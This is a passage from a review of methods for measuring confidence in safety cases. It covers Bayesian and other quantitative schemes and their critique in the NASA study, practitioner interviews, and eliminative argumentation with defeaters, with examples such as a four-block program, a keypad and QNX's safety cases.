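Littlewood and Wright used invented probabilities, so they showed that the effect is possible but not how common it is. Their result is a reason for caution about any scheme that adds up favourable evidence without considering how the items depend on one another. It is not an argument against using probability, because they needed a Bayesian model to find the effect.

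The schemes also needed numbers that nobody had measured. Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, describes how Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright asked twelve experts to estimate how likely an example system was to fail. After the experts heard one another's views and revised their estimates, three still gave the system a very high failure rate, and the average estimates of the other nine seem to have differed by a factor of 100 or more. A formula that uses such estimates will give very different results depending on whom the analyst asks.

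Weaver, a doctoral student at York, objected to Bayesian networks in 2003, partly because they require a conditional probability for every step from premises to conclusion. He proposed grading claims on a few assurance levels, with tables showing how the levels combine. In his example, two different premises at level 3 could support a conclusion at level 4. He offered no evidence that the tables were sound and recommended using them only with further justification.

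In 2011 Wassyng and colleagues complained that safety cases for software lacked the scientific basis and measurement found in fields such as civil engineering. They wrote that safety cases also lacked an "objective, repeatable assessment" of how much confidence a system's safety deserves. They wanted better measurement and did not reject numbers. Goodenough and colleagues quoted the complaint in 2012, when they proposed measuring confidence by the Baconian count of eliminated doubts.

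Graydon reviewed five ways of expressing confidence in 2013, including Bayesian networks and Baconian counts, and found none suited to every use. To test whether the networks help, he suggested giving safety experts the same evidence and asking how confident they were in the main safety claim. Half would use a Bayesian network and half something simpler, such as traffic-light ratings. If the network users agreed with one another no more than the others did, the extra work would be hard to justify. Estimates that disagree cannot all be right, although experts could also agree on a wrong one.

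### The NASA study

Graydon and Holloway made a much closer examination at NASA's Langley Research Center in late 2015, which NASA published in May 2016. The first eliminative proposals had appeared four years earlier, so the study cannot have caused the turn to elimination, but it gave researchers who had already turned to it a stronger case.

They found twelve techniques, described in fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative, and one used a weighted average. For each technique, they looked for evidence that its results were trustworthy enough to help decide whether a critical system should enter service. They then tried to reproduce the published example. If they could, they changed it, often to an extreme, and checked whether the answer still made sense. They kept the original weights and formulas where they could, so that nobody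 could accuse them of misusing the technique.

Only two teams had tested their own techniques on people. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments and compared their answers with the formulas' results. On verbal scales of four and six steps, the formulas typically differed from a student's answer by about one step, roughly as much as a student's own answers differed when judging the same argument twice. This was encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to set up the formulas. Nair and colleagues presented their technique to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral, but the experts had no data on its accuracy.

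Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques and could not test the other three. Two came without an example that they could reproduce. For the third, a Bayesian scheme by Hobbs and Lloyd, they reproduced part of the example but did not understand its statements well enough to devise a fair variation.

#### One bad hazard among twenty-one

Graydon and Holloway expanded the example for Ayoub and colleagues' scheme from two hazards to 21. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the software that checked the proof for hazard 20, so the proof did not show what it should. That cut the sufficiency of the evidence for this hazard from 0.800 to 0.050.

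| Version of the argument | Sufficiency of the top claim |
|---|---|
| All 21 hazards have good evidence | 0.801 |
| The proof for hazard 20 is worthless | 0.765 |
| Hazard 21 has occurred far more often than the limit allows | 0.777 |
| The proof for hazard 20 is worthless, and analysts treat hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard | 0.079 as printed, but about 0.555 by the scheme's formula |

The top figure hardly changes when the proof fails, because each hazard counts for less than 5% of the average. Ayoub and colleagues had rejected arguments whose uncertainty was very high relative to their sufficiency. The argument still passes that test if the proof is worthless, or even if operating records show that a hazard occurs too often. A sensible engineer would investigate either problem before the system entered service.

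The last row concerns how analysts divide up hazards. They could list nineteen dangerous states separately or as one broad hazard without changing the system or the evidence. Graydon and Holloway report that merging them cuts sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.079 and makes the argument unacceptable. The 0.079 appears to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing the total for the three hazards left after merging by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555, with an uncertainty of only about 0.07, so the argument would still be acceptable.

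The corrected figure weakens the criticism but does not remove it, because a change of wording still lowers sufficiency by 0.21. An analyst could avoid the fall by giving the merged hazard nineteen times the weight of each of the others. Ayoub and colleagues did not explain how to choose weights, and used equal ones in their example. Even with better weights, the average would still hide the worthless proof.

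#### A hazard list that nobody trusts

Zhao and colleagues published a Bayesian scheme in 2012. Their example is an argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. One input to the calculation is confidence that the list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway changed only that input.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
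|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Someone almost certain that the list omits a hazard should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. The Nimrod's safety case omitted the route by which overflowing fuel could reach the hot duct. If an analyst had strongly suspected such a gap, the confidence figure would have fallen by less than four percentage points.

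The result comes from one of the example's probability tables, which gives at least an 80% chance that the argument's premises are adequate even if the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues had called these numbers "very arbitrary" and said that experts should discuss them in practice. The counterexample shows that one questionable entry can make the most important doubt in a safety case almost irrelevant, and that a reader who sees only the final percentage would not know. It does not show that a Bayesian network must fail here, because a stricter table would give a more sensible answer.

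#### How far the criticism reaches

Several other techniques also let favorable evidence mask unfavorable evidence. Graydon and Holloway applied a scheme by Duan and colleagues to a strong proof that some software was correct and a failed test of the same software. The scheme gave 49% belief that the software was correct and 49% disbelief. Adding a fairly weak code inspection raised belief to 51%. Engineers would normally find out why the test had failed, since the cause might be something that neither a proof nor an inspection can reveal, such as a wrong compiler setting.

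A questionnaire in the scheme by Nair and colleagues asks whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled the hazard list. Graydon and Holloway imagined a list compiled by two engineers with a long record of incompetence. The truthful answer would be "absolutely", because the record is information on their competence, and that answer would raise confidence in the list.

The scheme by Cyra and Górski has the opposite weakness. It multiplies the figures for individual hazards, so small doubts accumulate. In one variation, the assessor had high confidence or better in the control of all twenty hazards, but the scheme gave very low confidence in the system's safety. Graydon and Holloway's view that this is implausible is debatable, because someone who is 95% sure of each of twenty unrelated claims should be only about 36% sure that all twenty are true. The more serious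 objection is that the scheme gave similar results for a system with ordinary small doubts and for one with evidence that a hazard was out of control.

This disagreement shows a limit of the method. Nobody knows the correct level of confidence for these arguments, so Graydon and Holloway had to judge which answers were implausible. Most of their judgments are hard to dispute, but they chose extreme cases, and a technique that fails on those might work well on ordinary ones. They accepted this possibility, but replied that the technique's developers would need experiments or historical studies to show that it does.

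They also considered the argument that assessors need some measure of confidence and have nothing better. In their view, an unproven number can do more harm than an equally unproven judgement in words, because readers tend to trust its apparent precision. They did not blame probability theory. The study weakens the case for these calculations, but it did not compare any of the techniques with a search for doubts, so it provides no evidence that eliminative reasoning works better.

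Graydon and Holloway suggested how developers of techniques for quantifying confidence could show that their techniques work. Different people applying a technique to the same argument should get similar answers. The answer should not change much between equally acceptable arguments for the same system. Over many systems, higher confidence should go with fewer accidents, though this is hard to check because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

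### Repairing the calculations

Some researchers responded by proposing better formulas. In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) blamed many of the odd results on how Bayesian networks treat false premises. A network adds the probability that the conclusion is true and all the premises hold to the probability that the conclusion is true and some premises fail. Analysts can rarely estimate the second probability reliably, and a guess that is too high keeps confidence high even when a crucial premise is false, as in the example by Zhao and colleagues.

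Nešić and colleagues leave that part out and calculate a lower limit for confidence. They also define what it means for a claim to be true and for evidence to support it, because experts who understand these terms differently produce figures that nobody can compare. They report that their method behaves as expected on the cases that Graydon and Holloway used against earlier techniques. But they knew those cases when they designed the method, so this result shows that they fixed known faults, not that different analysts would reach similar figures or that the figures would predict accidents.

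Another defence is to use the numbers only for comparison. In sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes one input at a time to see which most affects confidence in the top claim. In the algorithm example, making the tests completely trustworthy would raise overall confidence only from about 58% to 59%, whereas raising confidence in the proof from 50% to 90% would raise overall confidence to about 92%. The engineers should therefore get the proof checked, and this would hold even if the original estimates were moderately wrong.

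Hobbs and colleagues extended this idea after engineers discovered, with the safety case already finished, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. The fault cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment. A tree diagram does not show such connections, because the affected tests may sit on different branches. They therefore attached further details to each item of evidence, such as who produced it, with what equipment, and who approved it and when.

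They tried the method on a safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. Their program flagged that an approver, Jane Green, had accepted a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. It then recalculated confidence as if none of Green's approvals could be trusted. Confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%, because Green had approved almost all the verification reports. A manager who saw this before the system entered service could have had someone else check the reports.

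Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that experts struggle to give accurate confidence levels, and that software can turn rough estimates into absurdly precise results. They argue that their method avoids both problems because it treats the original figures as starting points and compares them as ratios. If all the estimates are somewhat too high, the ratio between two results may still be roughly right. But they report a fall of 67.68% where "about two-thirds" would do, which invites the false precision they warn against.

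Ratios also cannot correct a model that gives its inputs the wrong importance. In the 21-hazard example, the worthless proof reduces sufficiency by only about 4%, so a sensitivity analysis would rank it low. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, the analysis would rank the completeness of the hazard list as unimportant. The method works best when the formula is sound and only the inputs are rough. It then supports a search for counterevidence by identifying the doubts that would reduce confidence most if true. The doubt about Green's approvals is an undermining defeater, and the calculation gives a reason to examine it first.

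In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) changed both the inputs and the formulas. Certus is a small programming language for describing confidence in a safety case. Its users choose words such as "low" or "very high", and the language represents each word as a fuzzy set, a set that numbers can belong to partly. In one example, "high" fully includes values from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly includes values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9.

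Users also write the rules for passing confidence up the tree. In an example about adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, one rule caps the confidence from a source code inspection at "high". Another limits how much confidence a claim can gain from removing a single defeater. Reviewers can read and object to these rules much more easily than they can a table of probabilities.

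The quality of the answer still depends on the rules. If a rule takes the lowest confidence among several branches, a strong branch cannot hide a weak one. But the built-in rule for merging several judgements averages them, so it could hide one bad result among many good ones, much as the scheme by Ayoub and colleagues did. Diemert and Weber compared the cruise-control result with an earlier Bayesian figure of 0.39 and found the two broadly consistent, but agreement between two unproven methods is weak evidence for either. They say they still need studies to show that engineers can use Certus and that its results are trustworthy.

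### What practitioners use

These methods have had little influence on everyday work, according to interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) asked the participants how they judged whether to believe the claims in a case. The participants averaged 16 years of experience in assurance, and nine had worked on cases for cars, including autonomous vehicles.

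| Finding | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Had used independent or peer review | 19 |
| Had used defeaters | 12 |
| Had used checklists | 9 |
| Had used a quantitative method on a real system | 2 |
| Had a negative opinion of quantitative methods | 13 |
| Had a positive opinion of quantitative methods | 1 |

Thirteen participants knew of quantitative methods but had never applied them to a real system, so lack of awareness does not explain why the methods are little used. Some doubted that the methods worked at all, and some added that a baseless number is worse than none because people trust numbers. One expected trouble explaining to a regulator where a figure such as 86% had come from. Others did not know whether 0.82 was enough to put a system into service, or what to do if two analysts chose different inputs.

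The amount of work also discouraged people. Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian method needs about two numbers for every element of an argument, so an industrial case with 500 elements would need about 1,000. Someone has to choose each number, and a reviewer should check it.

The interviews are better evidence of why people avoid these methods than of how many do. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks. Diemert had written about eliminative argumentation with Goodenough and Weinstock, so those networks may include an unusually high proportion of people who use defeaters. Most of the participants who disliked quantitative methods had never used one on a real system, and their opinions cannot show whether the methods give accurate results.

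The only participant who clearly favoured a quantitative method was also enthusiastic about defeaters. This person's organisation had already written safety cases for several releases of a product when it first searched a safety case for reasons to doubt it. The search revealed about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, about 12 of them hard to fix. The participant found Bayesian methods useful because experts find it easier to correct a proposed figure than to produce one from scratch.

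Participants also had doubts about the methods they preferred. One thought people relied too much on peer review. Those who used defeaters generally found them valuable but did not know when to stop looking for more, and some worried that leaving resolved doubts in a safety case would invite criticism from readers unfamiliar with the method.

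## Eliminative induction enters assurance, 2012 to 2015

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed their method of arguing from defeaters between 2012 and 2015. Like the inventors of the formulas, they wanted to measure confidence, but they proposed to do it by counting eliminated doubts.

### The question behind the proposal

Goodenough and colleagues opened their 2012 report with the small argument about hazards A and B. They asked how confident a reader should be that the system is safe, what "confident" means, and what further work would raise that confidence. They found no adequate answers. People expected to recognise confidence when they saw it, but without a clear definition they could not decide sensibly where to spend a limited assurance budget.

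The method's inventors did not start from an accident or a concern about bias. They mentioned neither the Nimrod nor confirmation bias in the 2012 report or the 2013 paper, and Goodenough mentioned neither in the slides he used to explain the method in May 2015. Two of the three inventors made the connection later. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) wrote that arguments which try to prove directly that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, and gave the Nimrod as their example. They recommended the method because it puts doubt at the centre of the argument, but added that listing doubts does not cure the bias unless somebody also asks whether the list is complete. Concern about bias may therefore explain why the method appealed to later users.

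Theories of argument in law and artificial intelligence are often about choosing the conclusion that the evidence best supports, such as which of several suspects robbed a bank. A safety case is meant to support a single claim, so Goodenough and colleagues decided early on that they could leave out the exchange of argument and counter-argument. This suggests that bias was not their main worry, because if it had been, they would probably have wanted to keep an opponent in the process.

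Their nearest forerunner was a 2011 proposal by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, who had noticed that safety cases became long and rambling when authors mixed claims about the system with reasons for trusting those claims. They moved those reasons into separate confidence arguments, one for each important step in the safety argument. Each confidence argument had to show that the step had credible support, that the authors had identified the gaps in their knowledge, and that the remaining gaps were acceptable. In their insulin pump example, one such step leads from the control of individual risks, such as dangerously low blood sugar, to the claim that the pump is safe for routine use.

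Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues put the case for confidence in a separate argument and left readers to judge it qualitatively. In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues kept the separate argument but built it from defeaters and the evidence against them, and they counted how many defeaters had been eliminated.

### One test of a four-block program

Their main example is a program with four basic blocks. A basic block is a sequence of instructions with one entrance and one exit. The program has two paths, and a tester runs one successful test along the path through blocks 1, 2 and 4. The example concerns only "egregious" errors, which make the program fail every time it runs the faulty statement. Calling a function that doesn't exist can be such an error. How confident should the tester now be that no block contains an egregious error?

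Goodenough and colleagues listed eight reasons for doubt.

| Kind of defeater | Doubts | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | There is an egregious error in block 1, in block 2, in block 3 or in block 4 | 3 out of 4 |
| Undercutting | A block could run successfully and still contain an egregious error | 1 out of 1 |
| Undermining | The tester wrongly judged the test a success; the results belong to another version of the program; the record of which blocks ran is wrong | 0 out of 3 |
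| All | | 4 out of 8 |

The test removes the rebutting doubts about the three blocks it ran. The definition of an egregious error removes the undercutting doubt, because a block with such an error could not run successfully. Nobody has yet offered evidence against the undermining doubts, though the tester could address the one about versions by reviewing how the team tracks changes to the program. The total is 4|8, meaning that four of the eight doubts have been removed.

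The claim about the blocks supports the broader claim that the whole program has no egregious errors. That step has its own undercutting defeater, which is that the programmers may have overlooked a block when they drew the diagram. Until somebody deals with this possibility, the record for the broader claim is 4|9.

To assess a claim higher in the tree, engineers pool all the doubts about the claims below it, count each doubt once, and add any that apply only to the higher claim. In the argument about hazards A and B, suppose they have eliminated i of m doubts about hazard A, j of n about hazard B, and k of p that concern only the top claim. There is always at least one doubt that concerns only the top claim, because the rule connecting it to the claims below might fail.

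- If the two hazards have no doubts in common, the record for the top claim is (i + j + k)|(m + n + p).
- If every doubt on one hazard's list is also on the other's, the record is (max(i, j) + k)|(max(m, n) + p), where "max" means the larger of the two numbers.

Suppose the record is 3|4 for hazard A and 4|6 for hazard B, and the possibility of a third hazard is one more doubt, still unresolved. If the two lists of doubts don't overlap, the top claim gets 7|11, which leaves four doubts unresolved. If all four doubts about hazard A are also on hazard B's list, it gets 4|7, which leaves three. If the lists overlap only in part, the counts lie between these extremes.

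Counting a shared doubt once avoids double counting, but it also makes the argument look better, which is hard to defend. Suppose the evidence about both hazards came from the same untested instrument. A fault in that instrument would undermine both branches at once, which is usually worse than a fault affecting only one. Under the rule, this counts as one remaining doubt, whereas two separate untested instruments would leave two.

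### The keypad and the confidence map

In their 2013 paper, Goodenough and colleagues put the claims, the evidence, the rules connecting them and the defeaters into one diagram, which they called a confidence map. Each defeater appears in a red octagon, and its text begins with "Unless" if it attacks a claim or a rule and with "But" if it attacks evidence.

The example is a medical device whose users enter settings on a keypad. The top claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design. Goodenough and colleagues asked what would make someone doubt this and suggested three design errors: a user might press two keys by accident, different users might read the markings differently, or the keypad might register one press twice. They also wrote out the rule, unstated in a conventional diagram, that the claim holds if the designers have dealt with all the identified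 errors. The rule's undercutting defeater is that the designers may have missed an error.

They then examined the doubt about the markings. A conventional safety case would only support the claim that the markings are unambiguous, citing a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. The confidence map also gives reasons why this evidence might be wrong or insufficient.

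| Doubt about the claim that the markings are unambiguous | Status |
|---|---|
| **Analysis of the design reveals ambiguities** | Broken down into the next two |
| The reviewers examined a design that is not the current one | Eliminated |
| The review process was deficient | Eliminated |
| **Users made errors because they misread the markings** | Broken down into the next four |
| The logs are inaccurate | Eliminated |
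| There were too few trials to meet every situation that could expose an ambiguity | Eliminated |
| The users in the trials were not typical | Remains |
| The conditions of use were not typical | Remains |

The table contains eight defeaters, but only six count, because the rule is to count only those at or nearest the ends of the branches. The two in bold are general doubts that more specific ones have replaced. If the review was sound and covered the current design, the general doubt about the design analysis is gone, so counting it too would be double counting. Engineers have eliminated four of the six, which is recorded as 4|6.

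The example also shows how much of the record depends on judgement. The map gives a reason for eliminating only one of the four doubts, that the review process was deficient. The reason is that the process followed accepted practice for reviewing user interface designs. Goodenough and colleagues marked the other three as eliminated without giving evidence, as their method allows when authors decide that no further doubt is credible. A reviewer can see each decision and ask, for instance, how anyone knows that the logs are accurate. But a reader who sees only "4|6" cannot distinguish the doubt eliminated for a stated reason from the three merely judged unimportant.

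This way of counting corrects a weakness in the four-block example. Some of the eight doubts depend on one another, although Goodenough and colleagues wrote in 2012 that none did. If the test results belong to another version of the program, the test has not cleared blocks 1, 2 and 4. Under the 2013 rule, the three unanswered doubts about the test would replace the doubts about those blocks. The same argument and evidence would then give a record of 1|5 instead of 4|8, with four doubts remaining in both cases.

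### The case against ordinary probability

Goodenough and colleagues used the four-block program to explain why they did not want to measure confidence by the probability that a claim is true. They supposed that one block in a thousand contains an egregious error. Before any testing, the probability that all four blocks are free of such errors is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. After the test, only block 3 is in doubt, and the probability is 0.999. It has risen by only about 0.003, although the test has removed three of the four doubts. They thought the change from 0|4 to 3|4 better showed why the test should increase confidence.

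The contrast depends on whether one looks at the probability that the program contains an egregious error or the probability that it doesn't. The probability of an error falls by three-quarters, from about four in a thousand to one in a thousand, so the test's effect is just as clear in ordinary probability when it is expressed as a risk. Engineers who work on critical systems usually do express it that way, because the difference between a 99.6% and a 99.9% chance of no such error may determine whether a system is acceptable.

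A stronger argument for the count is that it does not need the figure of one in a thousand. Somebody would have to find that figure for the particular programmers and kind of code, and the probability depends heavily on it. If one block in ten contained an error, clearing three of the four blocks would raise the probability from about 0.66 to 0.90. The record goes from 0|4 to 3|4 at either error rate, and the list behind it shows that block 3 is the place to look next. But this means the record is the same for careful and careless programmers, and a manager deciding whether to release the program would want to know which wrote it.

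Goodenough and colleagues accepted that people want to know how likely a system is to be safe, and proposed putting the probability into the claim itself, as in "the system is safe with 99.99% probability". Engineers would then list the reasons to doubt that claim and count how many they had eliminated, as a measure of the state of the argument rather than of the system's safety.

### When another test adds nothing

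The four-block program shows most clearly what the researchers meant when they called a passed test meaningless by itself. If the tester runs the same path again, the program succeeds again, but the second test removes no more doubts. The first test already removed the doubts about the other blocks, and repeating it cannot remove the doubt about block 3.

The keypad example applies the same idea to evidence from users. Error-free logs would look the same whether the users were typical or already knew the device well. Someone who counts error-free sessions may never ask which it was. Building a confidence map requires stating what the logs are supposed to rule out, which raises the question of who the users were.

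The principle works perfectly in the four-block program because Goodenough and colleagues defined an egregious error as one that appears on every run, so one successful run rules it out. They noted that a block can also contain errors that appear only on some runs, and that repetition does help rule those out. If an error appears in one run in a hundred, a single success is almost no evidence that it is absent. But if such an error were present, there would be less than a 1% chance of 500 independent runs all succeeding.

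The method can deal with this kind of error if whoever applies it decides in advance how many runs would remove the doubt. Goodenough and colleagues gave the example of a doubt that 15,000 successful tests would eliminate. They accepted that 30,000 successful tests would not increase confidence further, because the doubt would already be gone.

In ordinary statistics, 15,000 tests without a failure support the claim, with 99% confidence, that the system fails less than about once in 3,300 uses, provided the tests fairly represent real use. With 30,000 tests, the figure is about once in 6,500, so the extra tests roughly halve the failure rate that engineers can rule out. Goodenough and colleagues could answer that anyone who needs the lower rate should put it in the claim, which would add a doubt that only the longer series of tests could remove. This is a fair answer, but it makes the record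 depend on where somebody set the threshold, so that a team that has passed 14,999 tests has the same record as a team that has run none.

In 2015 the group used an example, reproduced by Graydon, that could give credit for passing part of a series of tests. The claim is that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses. Establishing this with 99% statistical certainty takes 4,603 random tests without a failure. The group split this requirement into one doubt about the first 4,100 tests and another about the remaining 503. A team whose system had passed the first 4,100 would have eliminated one doubt. By the ordinary calculation, the team would already be about 98.3% certain of the claim, so the two doubts are far from equal.

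### What the count leaves out

Goodenough and colleagues found one serious limitation themselves. They had argued that the four-block program was free of egregious errors because each block was free of them. They could equally have argued that each of the program's two paths was free of them. The test covered only one path, so the record for these doubts would be 1|2 instead of 3|4, even though the program, the test and the claim are the same. They concluded that nobody should compare such records directly or think that an argument with 3|4 is better than one with 1|2.

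They pointed out that one doubt remains in either version, and in 2013 they developed this into a general answer. They wrote that the denominator "is not so interesting". Residual doubt, meaning the defeaters that nobody has eliminated, matters more because it explains why confidence is less than total. In the keypad example, the two remaining doubts, about untypical users and untypical conditions, deserve more attention than the 4|6.

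This answer removes one easy way to inflate the record. An author could turn 4|6 into 8|10 by splitting a settled doubt into five smaller ones, but two doubts would still remain. The number remaining still depends on wording, however. The two doubts about the keypad trials could be written as a single doubt that the trials were unrepresentative. In a program whose untested path ran through three extra blocks, an author could report three remaining doubts by counting blocks or one by counting paths. The NASA study found a similar sensitivity to how analysts divide up hazards, in a scheme that did not count doubts.

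The number of remaining doubts can rise even when engineers collect good evidence. Suppose the keypad's designers have finished the review but have not yet tried the keypad on users. They have dealt with both doubts about the review, but the general doubt about user errors remains, so the record is 2|3. They then run trials that log no errors. Four specific doubts replace the general one, and two of them remain. The record is now 4|6, with two doubts remaining instead of one.

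Most engineers would rightly be more confident after the trials than before, because the new doubts are much narrower than the old one. The count does not reflect this difference. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged a related gap. They were still investigating how their approach could explain why having two separate lines of evidence for the same claim, such as the review and the logs, seems to add confidence.

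#### Serious and trivial doubts

Doubts also differ in how likely they are to be true and how much damage they would do. In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues wrote that the numbers should reflect likelihood or importance. In a second paper in 2013, they gave the example of a claim with two defeaters, one more important than the other. Eliminating the more important one should justify more confidence, yet the record is 1|2 either way. They nevertheless decided that the method did not need weights. They argued that a developer would not pad a safety case with extremely unlikely hazards to claim credit for dealing with them, and would not pad an argument with trivial doubts either.

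Graydon answered with the example of an argument that software meets a safety requirement because it passed its tests. One doubt is that the engineers tested the wrong version, and another is that random memory errors corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. The second can't be ruled out completely but is so remote that some readers would find it absurd, yet each adds one to the count of doubts. He also pointed out that the numbers can mislead even when everyone is honest, because two analysts may divide the same uncertainty differently, as the researchers themselves had shown with blocks and paths.

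The researchers' reply answers remote doubts such as the corrupted report, which a sensible author would leave out. It does not address doubts that are worth listing but differ in importance. In the keypad example, the review may be worthless if the reviewers examined an obsolete design, but the logs still have some value if they come from slightly too few trials.

#### What Cohen's figures meant

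L. Jonathan Cohen's method allowed for the fact that some doubts matter more than others, but the Software Engineering Institute group left that part out. Graydon explains that, in Cohen's method, scientists in a field agree on a list of circumstances that could falsify a certain type of hypothesis, with the most important first. The first test varies the first circumstance, the second test varies the first two together, and so on, so a hypothesis that passes the third test must also have passed the first and second. Cohen wrote 3|5 to mean that a hypothesis had passed the third of five tests.

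The figure is a rank, like third place in a race. It shows that one hypothesis has better support than a similar one at 2|5, but not how much better, and it cannot rank hypotheses of different types. Cohen rejected simply counting the tests that a hypothesis had passed, partly because some tests matter more than others. He suggested that for a hypothesis about birds' plumage, whether the birds are mating is probably more relevant than the temperature. Without an agreed order of importance, eliminating two doubts out of three may be worth less than eliminating only the most serious one.

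The group took its account of Cohen largely from David Schum, who had extended the method to chains of reasoning. Schum's example is a witness who testifies that something happened. To believe the testimony, a listener has to accept that the witness is saying what he believes, that he believes what his senses told him, and that his senses were accurate. Each step raises its own questions, and Schum added up those left unanswered along the chain. But Graydon shows that Schum repeatedly warned against combining the grades algebraically, and suggests that he meant the sums only to illustrate how gaps in knowledge accumulate.

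In 2016 Duan and colleagues took the arithmetic further by converting the two counts into a beta distribution, a curve that describes uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. The curve's two parameters are the number of doubts eliminated and the number remaining. The curve narrows as the total number of doubts grows, so 8|12 represents less uncertainty than 4|6. But the average is about 0.67 in both cases, because it is the number of eliminated doubts divided by the total, the fraction that Goodenough and colleagues had told readers not to calculate.

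Graydon recommended renaming the count so that nobody would confuse it with Cohen's rank. He accepted that it might still be useful, since most doubts in real safety cases could turn out to be similar enough in importance for the errors to be small, but nobody had tested this. Researchers would need to show that the count helps people in a specific way, and that this help outweighs the harm done when a weaker argument gets a better score. He knew of no published study that had shown either. His objections concern the arithmetic and don't apply to the practice of listing doubts and explaining how engineers have dealt with each.

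### Eliminative argumentation

In February 2015 the group published a longer report that named the whole approach eliminative argumentation. The group still used confidence maps and the i|n record, and still counted the defeaters at or nearest the ends of the branches. According to Graydon, it now advised practitioners to focus on the number of remaining doubts instead of the number or fraction eliminated. The group also wrote that more work was needed to learn which ways of calculating confidence were useful and what effect the numbers would have in practice.

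One improvement in the 2015 version is that it uses two marks to end an argument, where the keypad map used one for everything the authors considered settled. "OK" on a rule means that the rule is true by logic and has no undercutting defeaters, as in the rule that a block with an egregious error cannot run successfully. "Assumed OK" means that the authors saw no point in raising further doubts. A reviewer can therefore tell proof from judgement and concentrate on the judgements.

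The method also became stricter about what may support a claim. Diemert and colleagues explain that the original form of eliminative argumentation required authors to name a doubt about a claim and then present claims or evidence against that doubt. They could not support the claim directly with smaller claims. This restriction forced them to say why each smaller claim mattered, but it also made simple arguments longer. Diemert and colleagues dropped it because engineers find it useful to divide a complex claim into parts that are easier to argue.

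Goodenough showed how the method works with a common type of evidence, the output of a tool that checks code for mistakes without running it. Suppose the tool finds no errors, and the developers conclude that the system is acceptably reliable. Some doubts concern the result itself. The tool may be unable to detect certain errors, the engineers may have misused it or left out some of the code, or reviewers may have dismissed a warning about a real mistake. Other doubts would remain even if the result were perfect, because such tools cannot detect many faults in timing, specification or user interface design.

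Engineers often call both kinds of problem "weak evidence", but they have different remedies. Using the tool better would address the first kind, while only other evidence, such as tests, could address the second. The same doubts about the tool would arise whenever engineers used this sort of evidence, so a team could keep a standard list of them. Such a list is the closest that assurance comes to Cohen's agreed lists of circumstances, although the doubts have no accepted order of importance.

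In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues discussed how to respond to evidence against a claim, using the example of a system that sometimes fails in the cold. Engineers could fix the system or narrow the claim to say that it works reliably above freezing. In 2015, Goodenough added two more responses. Engineers might show that the reported failure was not a failure, or they might accept it and have less confidence in the claim. If they accepted it, they would add a new doubt, or reopen an old one by lowering the probability that they had eliminated it. They could also leave the argument unchanged if the failure was consistent with a doubt already listed as remaining.

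This last option shows another gap in the record, which can stay the same when a possible weakness becomes a known one. Suppose someone discovers that only experienced nurses took part in the keypad trials. The map already lists untypical users as a remaining doubt, so the record stays at 4|6.

Lowering the "probability" that a doubt is gone also departed from the original method, in which a doubt was either eliminated or not. Ordinary probability played a larger part in the July 2015 slides *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015), which applied eliminative argumentation to mathematical proofs. A proof about a system is really a proof about a model of it. Even if the proof is valid, the model may not match the system, or the theorem may not express the property the engineers care about.

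One of their examples is a proof that nobody can start an engine without authorisation. To show that the model used in the proof is credible, the engineers point out that a tool derived it from the actual code and that the proof had failed on earlier versions of the model. The earlier failures help to remove a doubt, because a model on which every proof succeeds might be too simple to reveal a fault.

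Their other example is a physical triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a right angle between them. Pythagoras' theorem proves that the third side of a perfect triangle is 5. The claim is that the real triangle's third side is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. The proof is beyond doubt, but each of the two measured sides is accurate only to within 0.02 and the angle to within one degree, all with 99% confidence. Goodenough and Weinstock calculated that these errors leave only 66% confidence in the claim.

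An eliminative argument about the triangle lists the doubt that the sides and the angle differ too much from those in the model, but it does not show which measurement matters most. The calculation shows that the angle does, because an error of one degree in it changes the third side by about 0.042, while an error of 0.02 in either of the other sides changes it by less than 0.02. If the angle were exactly right, the claim would only just hold despite the remaining errors, so the engineers should measure the angle again.

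## Engineers try arguing from doubts, 2016 to 2026

The inventors of eliminative argumentation explained it with small examples, such as a keypad and a program with four blocks. In 2018, engineers at BlackBerry QNX tried it on a commercial product, an operating system that runs in cars, trains and medical devices. Auditors had already accepted six safety cases for the system. The engineers listed reasons to doubt that it was safe, and this turned up more than twenty problems that were missing from the earlier cases.

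### Two versions of every safety case

Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, described how QNX had worked until then. The company wrote safety cases for its operating system in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016. Its engineers wrote each argument twice, as a GSN diagram because external auditors expected one, and as a Bayesian belief network to convince QNX's own safety engineers.

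Hobbs thought GSN gave authors too few ways to express doubt. For example, a company might claim that its programmers are competent because they have all completed a training course. The training records may be accurate, but the teacher might have been new to the material or have concentrated on a different programming language. An author could colour a claim yellow to show there was evidence against it, but the notation had no way to handle the consequences. Authors also couldn't show that they relied on one item of evidence more than another.

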